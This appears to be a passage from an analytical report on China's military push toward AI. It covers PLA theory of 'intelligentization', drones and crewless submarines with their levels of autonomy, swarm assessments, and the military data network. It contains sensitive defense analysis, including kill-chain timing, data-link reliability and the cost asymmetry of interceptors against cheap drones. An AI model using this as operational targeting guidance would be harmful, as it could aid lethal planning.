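While it is adding AI, the PLA would gather operating data, check that the technology works and teach its people to trust it. Judging by the published description, the strike planning software that Semafor reported belongs to this phase, because it assists commanders within the existing structure. Rebuilding begins once the use of AI passes a "critical point" (临界点). The article does not define that point, which could be a share of weapons, of units or of decisions, so a planner could not use it to tell whether the PLA was close.

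They say even the last stage would not be simply "unmanned", since more autonomy would call for more human rules and supervision. They give no dates for the stages. In their account, a "contradiction" moves the force from adding AI to rebuilding around it, and then toward autonomy. The term comes from Marxist philosophy and means a tension that drives development. Here, new tools strain against old structures until the structures have to change.

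The scheme may explain why Xi used the word "gradually" in his July sentence. Anyone who thinks of intelligentization as a series of stages will expect to build it step by step. Sheng and colleagues wrote after Xi spoke and may have been following his wording, but Chinese writers were describing AI in stages well before then.

### The military agent

The military agent (军事智能体) is one component of the intelligent military system. Kong, Chen and Sun (2026) defined the term in *把握军事智能体建设规律*, published in the *PLA Daily* on 19 August, less than three weeks after Xi's talk. They wrote that a military agent is the sum of intelligent hardware, autonomous algorithms and rules of interaction in the military field. In commercial AI, the word 智能体 usually means a software agent, a program that carries out a task with little supervision, but Kong and colleagues also include the hardware.

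They list three main characteristics of military agents. Agents are autonomous, meaning that they can identify targets, assess a situation and plan their actions without a person operating them directly. Agents are also distributed, working in swarms and networks where a large group can do more than its members could separately. Finally, agents evolve by continuing to learn and improving their own algorithms through use.

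An agent combines algorithms, computing power, data and a platform. The paper calls algorithms the agent's brain, because they determine how accurately it perceives and how fast it decides. Computing power is its physique, and depends on energy use and resource allocation as well as chips. Data are its nourishment, and need to be varied and of good quality as well as plentiful. The platform is the vehicle, aircraft or other weapon that carries the rest. Its payload limits what the agent can do, since a drone, for example, has to carry a processor and battery that can run its algorithm.

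This definition excludes very little, because the paper presents these traits as main characteristics and not as conditions that every agent must meet. A robot vehicle operating alone is not distributed, and a drone whose software stays the same after delivery does not evolve, yet both might still count. The paper acknowledges that the "basic definition" keeps expanding as agents evolve, which makes the concept harder to pin down. It recommends sorting agents by type and level and judging them by their usefulness in combat, but it does not sort them.

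They also treat two of the stages of war as one, calling the agent a product of "informatized and intelligentized" war (信息化智能化战争). This avoids the argument that Iida described.

### What a year of the *PLA Daily* shows

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), published in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, examines every article on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all. A sample this broad is less likely than a single article to reflect only its authors' enthusiasm. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, chose 2023 because it followed Xi's remarks on intelligentization at the 2022 congress. AI or intelligentization came up in 132 of the articles, or roughly 36 percent.

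He found four areas in which many of the authors expected AI to be effective:

| Area | Articles | What the authors expected AI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Draft and test plans, predict results, suggest changes |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Operate in swarms, in deep water, at high altitude and along borders |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | Profile audiences and spread tailored messages or disinformation |
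| Situational awareness | 10 | Combine data from satellites, radars, undersea sensors and the internet |

"Cognitive domain operations" are attempts to influence what people, including an enemy's population and commanders, believe and feel. Some articles compared them to online advertising, which uses records of browsing and shopping to decide what to show each customer. Other articles covered training, logistics and weapons development.

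Decision-making appeared in more articles than unmanned weapons, and in four times as many as situational awareness. This emphasis on commanders and their staffs fits the word "system" better than the foreign reports' focus on drones does.

Some of the 2023 authors also divided AI's role in decision-making into phases. At first, officers would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model would take a commander's guidance and write reconnaissance plans, firing plans or a whole operational plan. Finally, AI would run the process from planning through combat. These phases closely resemble the stages Sheng and colleagues described three years later, but they cover only command.

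Takagi concluded that the writers understood AI's weaknesses well, including its need for labeled data, which wars rarely supply. They remained hopeful because they expected AI to create new forms of war without some of the old difficulties. He relayed a comparison with early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses left piles of manure in the streets until cars replaced them. He summed up the writers' outlook with the saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi was wary of this confidence. He noted that in the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others believed bombing alone could break an enemy's will, but no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone.

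Takagi does not explain how he sorted the articles, or whether one article could count in two areas. He also says the 2017 congress did not mention intelligentization. Xi's report to the congress did, but the mistake does not affect the survey. The year he surveyed was unusual because it came just after a party congress and the release of ChatGPT. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the articles' technical doubts are more dated than their list of uses.

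Other surveys help show how far such articles can be trusted. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, analyzed 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020. Most of the writers did not explicitly define intelligent warfare, and their differences suggested that the PLA had no official understanding of it yet. Wang and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, and found strong interest in using AI to shorten the kill chain but little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI. Takagi's newspaper authors had discussed both at length, so the choice of publication evidently affects the findings.

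Newspaper essays are partly teaching material. The *People's Navy* series that explained Xi's 2022 wording to sailors also included *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024). Such essays show which ideas the military press wants its readers to learn, and where it allows disagreement. They cannot show that the PLA has adopted an idea as doctrine, funded it or made it work. The 132 articles are also not independent opinions, because the *PLA Daily* is the CMC's official newspaper and its contributors are likely to write about whatever Xi has just emphasized.

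### Can the theory fail?

The theory describes its end state too loosely to test whether the PLA has reached it. The *PLA Daily* has applied it to training and information infrastructure as well as weapons, and Wang and colleagues found researchers who proposed humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers and make spare parts on the battlefield. A drone, a data center and an automated warehouse could all count as progress. Chai and Hsieh similarly found the slogans in one *PLA Daily* definition, including "brain-machine fusion", abstract and imprecise. This vagueness lets every service present its purchases as part of Xi's program.

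Parts of the theory set standards that the PLA could fail to meet. By Zhang Xicheng's standard, smart equipment that shares no data is an ornament, however much of it the PLA buys. If capability is supposed to evolve, units should be collecting data from exercises and receiving new software within days or weeks. If rules are to replace central control, the PLA should have written limits on what a machine or a small unit may do without asking, and should hold exercises in which it keeps working after losing contact with headquarters. A rebuilt force should have fewer layers of command and units that combine forces from different services.

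Outsiders could look for some of this in procurement notices, regulations and reports of exercises, although the PLA will keep much of it secret. Drones are easier to count, but their number is less informative because, under the theory, a military with thousands of them and an unchanged command structure would still be at the stage of adding AI. Sheng and colleagues do not say which stage the PLA has reached, but Zhang Xicheng's complaint about new equipment and old habits suggests that some units have barely begun.

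## What drones and other unmanned forces does the PLA have, and how autonomous are they?

The PLA has a stealth attack drone in service and flies several types of large reconnaissance drone. It is also testing ship-launched drones and crewless submarines, and at least one army brigade is experimenting with robot vehicles. In Chinese accounts of how these machines work, a person usually steers or supervises them. There is no public evidence that the PLA has a weapon that finds and attacks targets entirely by itself, but PLA writers want such weapons, and the PLA would have good reason to hide them.

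Most of the evidence on the PLA's unmanned forces comes from state television, official newspapers and public displays. A parade shows that the PLA has an airframe, or a realistic model of one. Television footage can show a machine working, but only in conditions that the PLA chose. Exercise reports show that a unit has certain equipment but rarely give quantities. An official statement that a weapon has entered service is stronger evidence, though outsiders can seldom check it. China has not announced its crewless submarines, so the evidence for them is mainly satellite imagery.

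### Four levels of autonomy

In their *People's Navy* article on unmanned forces, Zhao and Su contrasted ordinary unmanned systems with intelligent ones. Ordinary systems depend on "program control or command control" and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets, in favorable conditions. Intelligent systems would search, identify, decide and act without control from the rear, using authority that commanders had given them beforehand. Many real systems fall in between, with software doing part of the work while a person watches. This gives four levels:

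| Level | What the machine does | What people do during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out each command it receives | Steer it and fire its weapons over a data link |
| Pre-programmed | Follows a fixed route or list of steps | Nothing, because they chose the route and target before launch |
| Supervised | Works out part of the task, such as its path or formation | Watch, and approve or stop its actions |
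| Self-directed | Finds and selects targets and acts within limits set beforehand | Nothing once it is running |

A drone can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. It might land automatically, for instance, while an officer decides whether it drops a bomb. A report that calls a drone "autonomous" may therefore mean only that it flies itself.

### Attack and reconnaissance drones

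On 3 September 2025 the PLA showed a formation of new drones at a parade in Beijing for the eightieth anniversary of victory over Japan. According to *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026), the formation included armed reconnaissance drones, air superiority drones for fighting other aircraft, shipborne crewless helicopters, and "wingman" drones, which would accompany crewed fighters. Liang credits them with "autonomous collaboration", but a parade cannot show whether they are capable of it.

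One of those drones reappeared in December 2026 at the site of the Zhuhai airshow, its designation still secret. A stealth drone that the public had not seen before stood beside it. The Chinese military commentator Fu Qianshao could find no weapons bay or optical sensors on the new drone, and told state television that it might be a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or just a training target.

The GJ-11, a tailless stealth attack drone, shows how long it can take to move from parade to service. The PLA unveiled it in 2019, but the air force did not reveal that it had entered service until November 2025, in a short film. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) describes a broadcast of 9 November 2026 that added a first live-fire strike, in which the operators hit the target with their first shot. The article does not date the strike or identify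 the target. The hit shows that the aircraft can release a weapon accurately, but it is little evidence of how the GJ-11 would perform against jamming and air defenses.

The same broadcast contains the clearest public description of how the PLA controls a combat drone. Operators in a command cabin control the GJ-11 for the entire flight, sending instructions to manage its angle in the air. Training sessions usually last more than six hours, and a transport aircraft can carry the whole cabin to the front. This description suggests that the GJ-11 is close to being remotely controlled, although a flying wing without a tail also needs a computer to keep it stable.

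The 2025 film also showed the GJ-11 flying in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a radar-jamming J-16D. In *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, a *PLA Daily* article, Long, Yin and Sun (2026) call the three aircraft the "three musketeers" (三剑客) and assign them to "kicking in the door" in the first wave of an attack. The J-16D would jam the defenses while the stealth aircraft slipped through to strike. In *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, Newdick (2026) says Beijing "touts" this teamwork. His caution is reasonable, since flying in formation does not prove that the fighter's crew can direct the drone or that the aircraft share targets.

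Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator who is generally enthusiastic about PLA drones, distinguishes two ways drones can work with crewed aircraft. In one, a crewed aircraft directs drones to scout or attack. In the other, a drone uses advanced AI to fight alongside a crewed fighter as a real wingman. In Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026), he said such wingmen were still under development and "not yet a reality", more than a year after the PLA had paraded drones called wingmen.

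The reconnaissance drones get less attention but are probably more useful to the PLA today. State television has shown the WZ-7, which flies at up to 20,000 meters, patrolling over Huangyan Dao (Scarborough Shoal), a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. It also reported that Japanese military aircraft had tracked and photographed the WZ-7 from below. If that report is accurate, a foreign military has seen the WZ-7 in operation, and no one can say the same of the drones in the parade. The WZ-10 intercepts and locates radar signals, and the WZ-8 is rocket-powered and reaches about twice the speed of sound.

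On 4 August, five days after Xi's talk, a film on state television showed the GJ-3A, an armed reconnaissance drone, for the first time. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes it working with the WZ-7 and WZ-10 to supply intelligence to the army, navy and rocket force. In one scene, two aircraft finish their mission and a GJ-3A takes over the tracking. This coordination is closer to the PLA's idea of a system than a single advanced aircraft would be, though it depends on data links that the film does not explain. The PLA must have made the film and developed the drone, along with most equipment that has appeared since, well before Xi spoke.

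### Drones that fly from ships, and drones that carry drones

The GJ-21 is a naval version of the GJ-11. In late October 2026, it took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, the navy's first Type 076 amphibious assault ship, according to Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff* (2026). The ship displaces more than 40,000 tonnes and has an electromagnetic catapult, equipment for stopping aircraft on deck and an automated landing guidance system. An unnamed navy official told Xinhua that the navy could now operate stealth drones from large ships.

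A first takeoff and landing is weak evidence for that conclusion. AsiaOne's *China says stealth attack drone makes first takeoff, landing on amphibious ship* (2026) calls the event a "trial". *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076* (Trevithick, 2026) presents it as a Chinese claim, but describes signs over more than a year that the navy was preparing for it. Regular operations would mean launching several armed drones in succession, in bad weather and at night. Still, the navy went from first showing the GJ-21 in public, at the September 2025 parade, to a deck trial in less than fourteen months.

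Landing on a ship is hard because the deck moves and the pilot has to keep correcting the aircraft's height and direction. Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone's takeoff* (2026) therefore stresses the automated equipment. One expert it quotes thinks the navy could later adapt the drone for aircraft carriers. In January, Xinmin Weekly (2026) suggested that drones might begin routine training with the carrier *Fujian* during the year. The magazine also expressed hope that an improved GJ-11 would gain AI to make its own decisions, which implies that the current version lacks it.

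The Jiutian, a very large drone that could carry smaller ones, first flew in December 2025. Foreign and official accounts of its purpose differ. *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* (Honrada, 2026) describes a 16-ton "mothership" with a range of 7,000 kilometers, built to release more than 100 loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. *Dron chino de gran tamaño "Jiutian" realiza su primer vuelo* (Morales, 2025) describes it as a civilian aircraft for heavy cargo, rescue work and mapping.

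Both accounts could be right, because the Jiutian takes interchangeable loads. Morales puts its payload at 6,000 kilograms. If it carried 100 munitions, each could weigh at most 60 kilograms, including its share of the racks, so the swarm would consist of fairly small weapons. The first flight did not show that the aircraft can release a swarm or that the PLA has bought it.

### Robot vehicles on land

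The best-documented experiment on land comes from a brigade of the 82nd Group Army, an army corps. Long and colleagues report that the brigade has tested crewed Mengshi assault vehicles alongside unmanned equipment, with robot mine-clearing vehicles and scout drones showing the crews what is beyond their line of sight. In the three methods the brigade developed, unmanned vehicles go ahead and guide the crewed ones, travel beside them, or advance while the crewed vehicles cover them.

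In an attack through a minefield, for example, a drone would look for the defenders, a robot would clear a lane, and soldiers would follow in the assault vehicles, firing at anyone who tried to stop the robot. The article says the brigade's reconnaissance, strike and overall combat ability improved markedly but gives no measurements. It also does not explain how the robots are controlled, so they might be following a soldier's every command or finding their own way. It uses the verb "explored" (探索), which suggests a trial more than a standard way of fighting.

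Army units also have armed drones. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), a video dated 6 August, shows some of them scouting and then striking an unmanned boat. In March, Guo reported that unmanned equipment for land, sea and air had appeared in exercises in recent years, along with systems to counter it.

### Boats and submarines

The evidence is thinnest for unmanned surface vessels. The boat in the August video was the target, and Xinmin Weekly only forecast that unmanned warships would come into practical use faster in 2026.

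China appears to have the world's largest crewless submarines. Sutton (2026) reports in *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* that observers have seen two types, 35 and 45 meters long, in tests off Hainan. He estimates that they are six to eight times the overall size of the US Navy's Orca, and thinks the two designs are probably competing for the same role. For now, the submarines go to sea inside floating docks.

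A ship seen in satellite images of a Shanghai shipyard may replace the docks. It is about 200 meters long, with a hangar that could hold four of the big submarines and a stern open to the sea below, through which a cradle on twelve arms can lower them into the water. Honrada does not rule out a civilian purpose, but Sutton thinks the large internal hangar makes one unconvincing. In October, *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reported a smaller version built by Guangzhou Shipyard International. A second ship of similar design makes it less likely that the first is a one-off research project.

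*從新質戰鬥力檢視共軍水下作戰能力進程* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, concludes that the PLA has moved from testing underwater drones to deploying them. That may be true of smaller types, but it is too early to say the same of the giant ones.

These submarines need some autonomy because radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater. Operators cannot steer a submerged drone from a distant headquarters the way the air force steers the GJ-11, so it must at least follow a programmed route and cope with currents and obstacles on its own. It is unknown whether any of these submarines can choose a target.

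### What swarms can do

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one operator can direct many at once. In March 2026 state television broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of the Atlas swarm system, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Chinese Team Earns New World Record Using A Swarm* (Williams, 2026) reports that a manufacturer and a university set a Guinness record with 116 underwater drones. That swarm has no known link to the PLA.

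The most useful source on swarms is an assessment by a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense company, because it lists weaknesses as well as strengths. As Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarizes it, the institute warned that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat. It judged swarms on five abilities:

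| Ability | What CETC says Chinese swarms can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Regroup after losses, jamming or broken links | Keeping different kinds of machine together under heavy interference |
| Awareness | Combine several drones' sensors to find and locate targets | Spotting small targets against a cluttered background |
| Planning | Change formation, plot routes and share out tasks | Inventing tactics against an enemy who adapts |
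| Carrying out missions | Scout, strike and check the damage | Working with land and sea systems and other services |
| Learning | Improve through training and repeated trials | Improving by themselves during an operation |

CETC has an interest in praising this technology, so the weaknesses it admits are more credible than its claims. It admits that its swarms work best when all the drones are of one type. Mixed swarms, in which one drone might jam while another scouts and a third attacks, still need better algorithms and networks. Learning during an operation, on which Sheng and colleagues based their idea of a force that evolves in battle, is also an unsolved problem. CETC also complained of overlapping projects, incompatible standards and "hype".

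Most of what CETC describes is at the supervised level. The drones arrange themselves, but the Atlas system includes a command vehicle, and presumably someone in it chooses the mission. The published descriptions don't show whether that person must approve each target.

### How autonomous is each system?

| System | Best public evidence | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 attack drone | Air force film and state television; officially in service | Close to remote control |
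| GJ-21 naval drone | Xinhua report of a first deck takeoff and landing | Automated help with landing; control of weapons unknown |
| WZ-7, WZ-10 and GJ-3A | State television, with some foreign sightings of the WZ-7 | Not described; probably programmed routes under supervision |
| Wingman drones | Parade display | Meant to be supervised or self-directed; not demonstrated |
| Atlas swarm | State television demonstration | Supervised |
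| 82nd Group Army robots | *PLA Daily* account of unit trials | Not described |
| Jiutian | First flight | Not described |
| Giant submarines | Satellite images and observed tests | At least pre-programmed |

Nothing in the table is clearly at the self-directed level. The PLA could have such a weapon without showing it, and new software could make a supervised drone self-directed without changing how it looks. Foreign analysts who count airframes would miss that change. Displays are therefore a poor guide to who would control these weapons in a war.

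### What PLA writers learn from Ukraine and Iran

Long and colleagues argue that unmanned forces have moved from a supporting role to a leading one in modern armies. They point out that Russia announced a separate unmanned systems force in November 2025, and write that unmanned systems carried out about 80 percent of "fire strike missions" (火力打击任务) in Ukraine.

Their newspaper essay introduces that figure with "according to statistics" (据统计), but names no source and does not say which army or months the figure covers, so readers cannot check it. The figure is also easy to misread, because a share of missions differs from a share of damage. Suppose an army flies 80 drone missions and destroys a target on one in ten, while its artillery fires 20 missions and destroys a target on one in four. Drones would account for 80 percent of the missions but only eight of the thirteen targets destroyed,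 or about 62 percent. Drones are plainly central to the war in Ukraine, even if the 80 percent figure is wrong.

Other PLA writers care more about speed. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four *PLA Daily* articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom. Two air force researchers, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, wrote about Delta, the Ukrainian software that shares target data among units. They said it lets troops who already have the authority strike targets in their assigned area without asking again. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin argued that units in recent wars had missed targets while waiting for each level of command to approve. They added that large, fixed headquarters are easy to find and hit, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting after losing its headquarters.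 They would still keep major operations under central command.

Long and colleagues write that Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap and plentiful drone, repeatedly got past expensive defenses in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran because it is small, hard to identify and resistant to jamming. In its basic form, it flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it counts as pre-programmed on the scale used here. That makes it an awkward example for their article, which is about intelligent forces.

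Ukraine's experience may also be a poor guide to a war over Taiwan. Much of the drone fighting in Ukraine takes place near a land front, within reach of small battery-powered drones. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, too far for most of these drones to fly, so the PLA has reason to want larger drones, and ships or aircraft that can carry small ones closer.

### The cost of shooting down a cheap drone

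Long and colleagues put the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor, the American missile used against it, at $4 million. Dividing the interceptor's price by the drone's gives the cost ratio:

- $4,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 80
- $4,000,000 ÷ $20,000 = 200

The defender therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker on each exchange. Air defense crews often fire two interceptors at one target to improve their chances, which doubles the ratio to between 160 and 400. An attack by 100 drones would cost the attacker $2 million to $5 million and the defender $400 million, or $800 million with two interceptors for each drone.

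These sums compare only the prices of the two weapons, but a defender also has to consider what the drone would hit. If it has an even chance of destroying a $20 million radar, letting it through costs $10 million on average. Firing one interceptor for $4 million, or even two for $8 million, is cheaper, before counting any lives. If the drone is heading for an empty field, firing at it wastes the interceptor. The number of interceptors may matter more than their price, because a defender who uses them up on drones has none left for ballistic missiles.

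The ratio also holds only if the defender has nothing cheaper to fire. If an interceptor drone cost $5,000 (a made-up price), the defender would spend only a tenth to a quarter as much as the attacker. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?*, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026) of the PLA's National Defense University expect cheap drones to overwhelm advanced defenses by numbers, but they also expect lasers, microwave weapons and low-cost interceptors to improve.

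The PLA is practicing with such defenses itself. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a live-fire drill in which a brigade of the 75th Group Army faced a dense, low-flying swarm. The brigade used lasers and microwaves to break up the formation, sent interceptor drones after those that got through, and then fired anti-aircraft guns at the rest. Chinese manufacturers are also working on cheaper attack drones. *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) reports that the exhibits for December's Zhuhai show included two new low-cost drones designed for mass production.

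## How are sensors, commanders and weapons to be connected?

The PLA wants to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons through the network information system, the second item in Xi's July sentence. Parts of it already work. The Information Support Force, the PLA branch that runs it, is less than three years old. In the *PLA Daily*'s accounts of the force, links broke without anyone noticing, units refused to share data, and exercises stopped because a piece of information was missing.

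Those newspaper accounts are the main evidence on the subject. Typically, a unit fails at something, its party committee studies the problem, and the unit then succeeds. As with CETC's assessment of swarms, the failures are easier to believe than the successes, though a writer might exaggerate a failure to make the recovery look better. The accounts rarely name a unit or give a figure that an outsider could check.

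### What the network includes

In Xinhua's readout, Xi asked for deeper "use" of the network as well as further construction, which suggests that units have equipment they do not yet use well.

The network has roughly five layers, although Chinese writers divide it in different ways:

| Layer | What it includes | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, radars, drones, scouts | Nobody sees the target |
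| Communications | Cables, radios, satellite links, routers | Reports arrive late or not at all |
| Data | Databases, maps, shared formats, cloud storage | Software cannot read or compare the reports |
| Command software | The battlefield picture, planning tools, orders | Staff have to match targets and weapons by hand |
| Weapons | Missiles, guns, armed drones and their computers | Nothing can act on the order |

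*战场一张网 万物可“智联”* (Li Yue, Liu Qi and Jia Qilong, 2026), published in the *PLA Daily* six days after Xi's talk, presents the ideas of Yin Hao, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. In Yin's design for a future network, a radio, vehicle or drone registers automatically when its unit deploys. A control center then opens links between the terminals, and software works out the best route for data when someone needs it. If the enemy destroys part of the network, the routers coordinate to send data around the gap. The same network carries sensor reports, orders, fire missions and supply information, so planners could combine weapons from different formations for one attack and separate them again afterward.

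AI depends on all five layers because late or mismatched reports will cause errors in its output. For example, a program that ranks six ships by the threat they pose will give a wrong answer if two of the radar tracks arrive five minutes late and another uses a different set of coordinates.

Yin also wants AI to run the network. Terminals and routers would learn to predict faults and allocate capacity, and when a link was poor they would send only the essential meaning of a message. A drone might report "four trucks, heading east" instead of sending video. Yin admits that this has serious weaknesses. Computing power is scarce near the front, even if most of the processing takes place close to the sensors. An enemy could corrupt the data from which the algorithms learn, and engineers cannot easily trace why an algorithm made a particular decision. Because the AI and the network would depend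 on each other, a failure in either could deprive a commander of both.

### Who runs it

The PLA set up the Information Support Force on 19 April 2024, and Xi presented its flag. At the same time, the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had focused on cyber and space operations (Arthur, 2024, *China dissolves Strategic Support Force, focused on cyber and space*). According to 梁 (2025) in a Taiwanese army journal, the PLA now has four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and four supporting forces (space, cyberspace, information support and joint logistics). The separate cyberspace force is another reason to translate Xi's phrase as "network" rather than "cyber".

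Outside accounts differ on how much the Information Support Force does. *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (Arthur, 2024) lists its responsibilities as network information systems, communications support and possibly network defense. *習近平時期調整組建「信息支援部隊」之著眼與影響* (Chen, Wu and Liu, 2025), a study in a journal of Taiwan's defense ministry, says the force also has equipment for network and electronic attack and would seriously threaten a defender's use of radio and radar. The *PLA Daily*'s 2026 reports are about cables, data and software, which fits the narrower description better, though the newspaper would be unlikely to publicize offensive work.

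The CMC commands the new force directly, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage for joint operations. A signals branch inside the army would have little chance of persuading the navy to change its data formats. The new force has found this difficult even with the CMC's backing.

### Broken links and private data

*锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* (Liu, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports on a visit to one of the force's bases, which is building a cloud platform for the whole PLA with common data standards and connections. One unit held back for months because it feared that a new network interface would make its systems incompatible. The base's engineers spent three months writing adapters before data could flow. At another unit, an officer asked why the base was taking over "our resources". Some units treated their storage devices as their own property.

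The lack of shared data has disrupted training. One unit had to break off a simulated battle because it had no live information on the condition of a piece of equipment, and another stopped partway through a long move to plan a new route because it lacked accurate terrain data. On a warship, an update to combat data took several minutes because it passed through too many points. An engineer from the base cut the time by more than half, and Liu and colleagues say other units then used his method to fix nearly a hundred slow systems.

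Zhang Dapeng, Wang Shimeng and Li Lei (2026), in *在数智云端“铺路架桥”*, describe a similar case in a unit in the Karakoram mountains. Several of its stations earned top marks in separate tests, but when they worked together in an exercise and one station's link failed, the next station didn't know. One link was down for more than 20 minutes before anyone noticed, and the umpires ruled that the unit had lost.

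The unit then installed equipment that switches to another link when one fails, and a single platform that monitors all of them. Setting up a link across regions used to require telephoning each station and entering the settings by hand, but now takes one instruction and a few minutes. When an air force unit needed a link several thousand kilometers long to carry out a mission remotely, the stations built it in less than half a day. The paperwork alone would once have taken days. The air force may have been flying a drone, since the article mentions remote-control signals, but the article does not say so.

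These changes allow one person on duty to look after a whole area, and the unit has greatly reduced the number of people on watch at its stations. This is efficient in peacetime, but if an attack cut off the control center, fewer people would be at the stations to restore the links.

Some units are also short of equipment. *跑好“第一棒” 写好“源代码”* (Sun, Qi and Du, 2026), published two weeks before Xi's talk, describes a meeting at which a staff officer asked his unit's party committee for money to buy servers and training simulators that the unit urgently needed. His colleagues wanted to renovate buildings and put up light boxes and an honor wall. The committee sided with him and sharply cut spending unrelated to combat. Surprisingly, a unit in a force so important to Xi's plans had to seek money for servers from a discretionary fund.

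### The *Hainan* exercise

The best public example of the services sharing data is an early 2026 exercise in which the amphibious assault ship *Hainan* led a group of ships in delivering troops under threat. Long and colleagues write that the *Hainan*, as command ship, combined intelligence from the army, air force and rocket force into one picture of the battlefield. This would help a commander at sea avoid, for instance, sending landing craft toward a beach the rocket force was about to hit.

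The account is only two sentences long and comes from the PLA. It omits how old the information on the screen was and whether the ship kept its picture when someone jammed the links. Software may have merged the reports, or staff officers may have typed them in. The account also doesn't mention AI. By the PLA's definitions, putting several services' reports on one screen is informatization, so the exercise is evidence of progress on the network but not of an intelligent military system.

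### Norinco's strike system

Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, has shown a product that automates much more, the Intelligent Precision Strike System. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (March 2025), the system sends out drones and uses their live data to build a model of the battlefield. It then tracks targets, drafts a plan of attack, passes firing information to the weapons and carries out follow-up strikes. In a video Norinco showed at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, software did almost everything except give the command to fire.

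The video was an advertisement, so it shows what Norinco wants to sell but is poor evidence of how well the system works. Defense One also reports that the system directed drones in a recent PLA exercise. This matters more because it suggests that the PLA has tried the system, though armies test many products they never buy. Defense One presents the system as part of the Information Support Force's network but describes no contract or delivery. It also questions whether such tools would be reliable in complicated conditions and fit the PLA's centralized command.

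### What speed gains and what links cost

The main attraction of a system like Norinco's is a shorter kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An invented example shows how much time software might save. Suppose that the chain has five steps (finding the target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, approving the strike and checking the result) and that people need four minutes for each. Software then takes over the first three and does each in ten seconds. Ignoring the weapon's flight time, the totals are:

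- People do all five steps: 5 × 4 minutes = 20 minutes
- Software does three of them: (3 × 10 seconds) + (2 × 4 minutes) = 8.5 minutes

The chain now takes 8.5 minutes, less than half as long as before, so a target that moves every ten minutes might no longer escape. The two human steps take eight of those minutes. Doubling the software's speed would save only 15 seconds, while halving the time of the human steps would save four minutes, which creates pressure to remove people from the chain.

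The faster chain also depends on its data links. Suppose that it needs five of them, that each works 95 percent of the time, and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that all five work at once is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So the chain would fail about 23 times in 100, although each link is fairly reliable. If jamming reduced each link's reliability to 90 percent, the chain would fail about 41 times in 100. Officers working by telephone also need links, but they can notice a missing report and ask for it again, which software may not do.

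Adding a second, equally reliable path to every link raises each link's chance of working to 99.75 percent and the whole chain's to about 99 percent. These figures hold only if the two paths fail independently. The same jamming may disable two radios on similar frequencies, so a cable is a better backup for a radio than a second radio.

### Planning for damage

At least one unit of the Information Support Force is combining cable and radio in this way. Ma, Jia and Song (2026), in *信息支援部队某部打造便携式网信终端赋能机动作战*, describe a terminal weighing less than three kilograms that soldiers carry in a backpack. Previously, a support team had to lay fiber-optic cable to every new firing position. During one exercise, a veteran sergeant set off with the cable as usual. By the time he arrived, the firing unit had connected through the terminal, finished its simulated strike and started to pack up.

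Several terminals can form their own network, so scouts can send a target's position directly to scattered firing units. The unit still prefers cable for fixed positions because it is more reliable and harder to jam. Ma and colleagues say the terminals worked throughout an exercise with heavy interference, but they don't give a range, a data rate or the strength of the jamming.

In November, Li Jianping of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in *智能化战场倒逼网信体系“韧性重塑”* (2026) that network hubs have become prime targets because destroying one can disable many units. Early in the war in Ukraine, some Russian frontline headquarters used centralized networks, and when Ukrainian fire hit a headquarters, several units below it lost contact at once. Li reported that militaries are shifting from trying to prevent every hit to keeping a damaged network useful. Iran has separate cable, cellular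 and satellite links, and British forces are testing target-recognition software on vehicles so that troops can keep using it after losing contact with the rear. Li listed advance permission for local commanders to act when cut off as another measure, which is close to the PLA theory of delegated rules.

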